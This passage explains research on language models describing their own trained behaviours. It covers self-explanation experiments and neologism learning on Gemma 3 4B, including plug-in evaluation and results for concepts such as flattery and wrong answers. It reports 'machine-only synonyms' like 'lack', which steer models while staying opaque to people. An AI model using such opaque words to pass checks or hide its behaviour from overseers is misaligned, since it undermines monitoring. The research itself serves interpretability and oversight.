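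In another experiment, the researchers taught a model answers to nonsense questions while training it to explain its answers to ordinary ones. The model never saw an explanation for a nonsense question, but it correctly explained its behaviour on 90.5% of the nonsense questions it had learned and 79.8% of new ones. A version without the nonsense training explained this behaviour no better than chance.

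The model explains itself using its current weights, so its explanations can reflect changes that happen after researchers collect the training examples. People would need this to use the explanations for monitoring. But Guo and colleagues trained and tested each model on only one kind of influence. In the hint task, a model could also succeed by predicting how it would answer without the hint, and it never has to identify which concept led to its answer.

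### Teaching a model a new word

In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) changed the model much less. They added a new word to Google's Gemma 3 4B and trained only its embedding, the list of numbers that represents the word in the model's input, leaving all the existing weights unchanged.

To teach a word for one-sentence answers, for example, the researchers added "Give me a [new word] answer" to ordinary questions and paired each question with a one-sentence answer. Each word had 2,100 training examples, none of which described the word's meaning. They then asked the model for synonyms or a longer description. Apart from the new word, the model is the ordinary one, and it is explaining how it interprets that word.

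They checked each answer by what they call plug-in evaluation, which puts the description in the prompt in place of the new word. If $x$ is the resulting measurement, such as the number of sentences, the score is

$$\frac{x - x_{\text{normal}}}{x_{\text{training}} - x_{\text{normal}}}$$

where $x_{\text{normal}}$ is the model's usual value and $x_{\text{training}}$ is the value in the training examples. A score of 100% means that the description has the full intended effect. The results for some of the seven concepts were:

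| Concept | New word | Long description | First synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 17% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 13% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% |
| Average of all seven | 92% | 83% | 25% |

The long descriptions usually worked almost as well as the new words, so the model could describe most of these concepts. It did much worse with frequent use of "like", a habit it had learned to produce but could not describe well enough to reproduce.

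A high score doesn't guarantee an accurate description. Gemma described the word for wrong answers as meaning "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers". That is a different concept, since a wrong answer can be coherent. But a prompt that asks for incoherent answers will also produce wrong ones, so the description could still score well.

In an informal experiment, Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for the word that meant one-sentence answers. When Hewitt and colleagues asked it for "a lack answer", the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, which is 65% of the way to the training answers' average of 1.2. The word also shortened the answers of another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from a median of 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words "machine-only synonyms" because they have a consistent effect on models but make no sense to people.

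Researchers could use the same method for a category that has no name, by training a word on examples of the category and asking the model what the word means. Plug-in evaluation would still work, because it compares behaviour and doesn't require a correct definition. But the model might answer with another word like "lack", which would pass the test even though people still couldn't understand the category.
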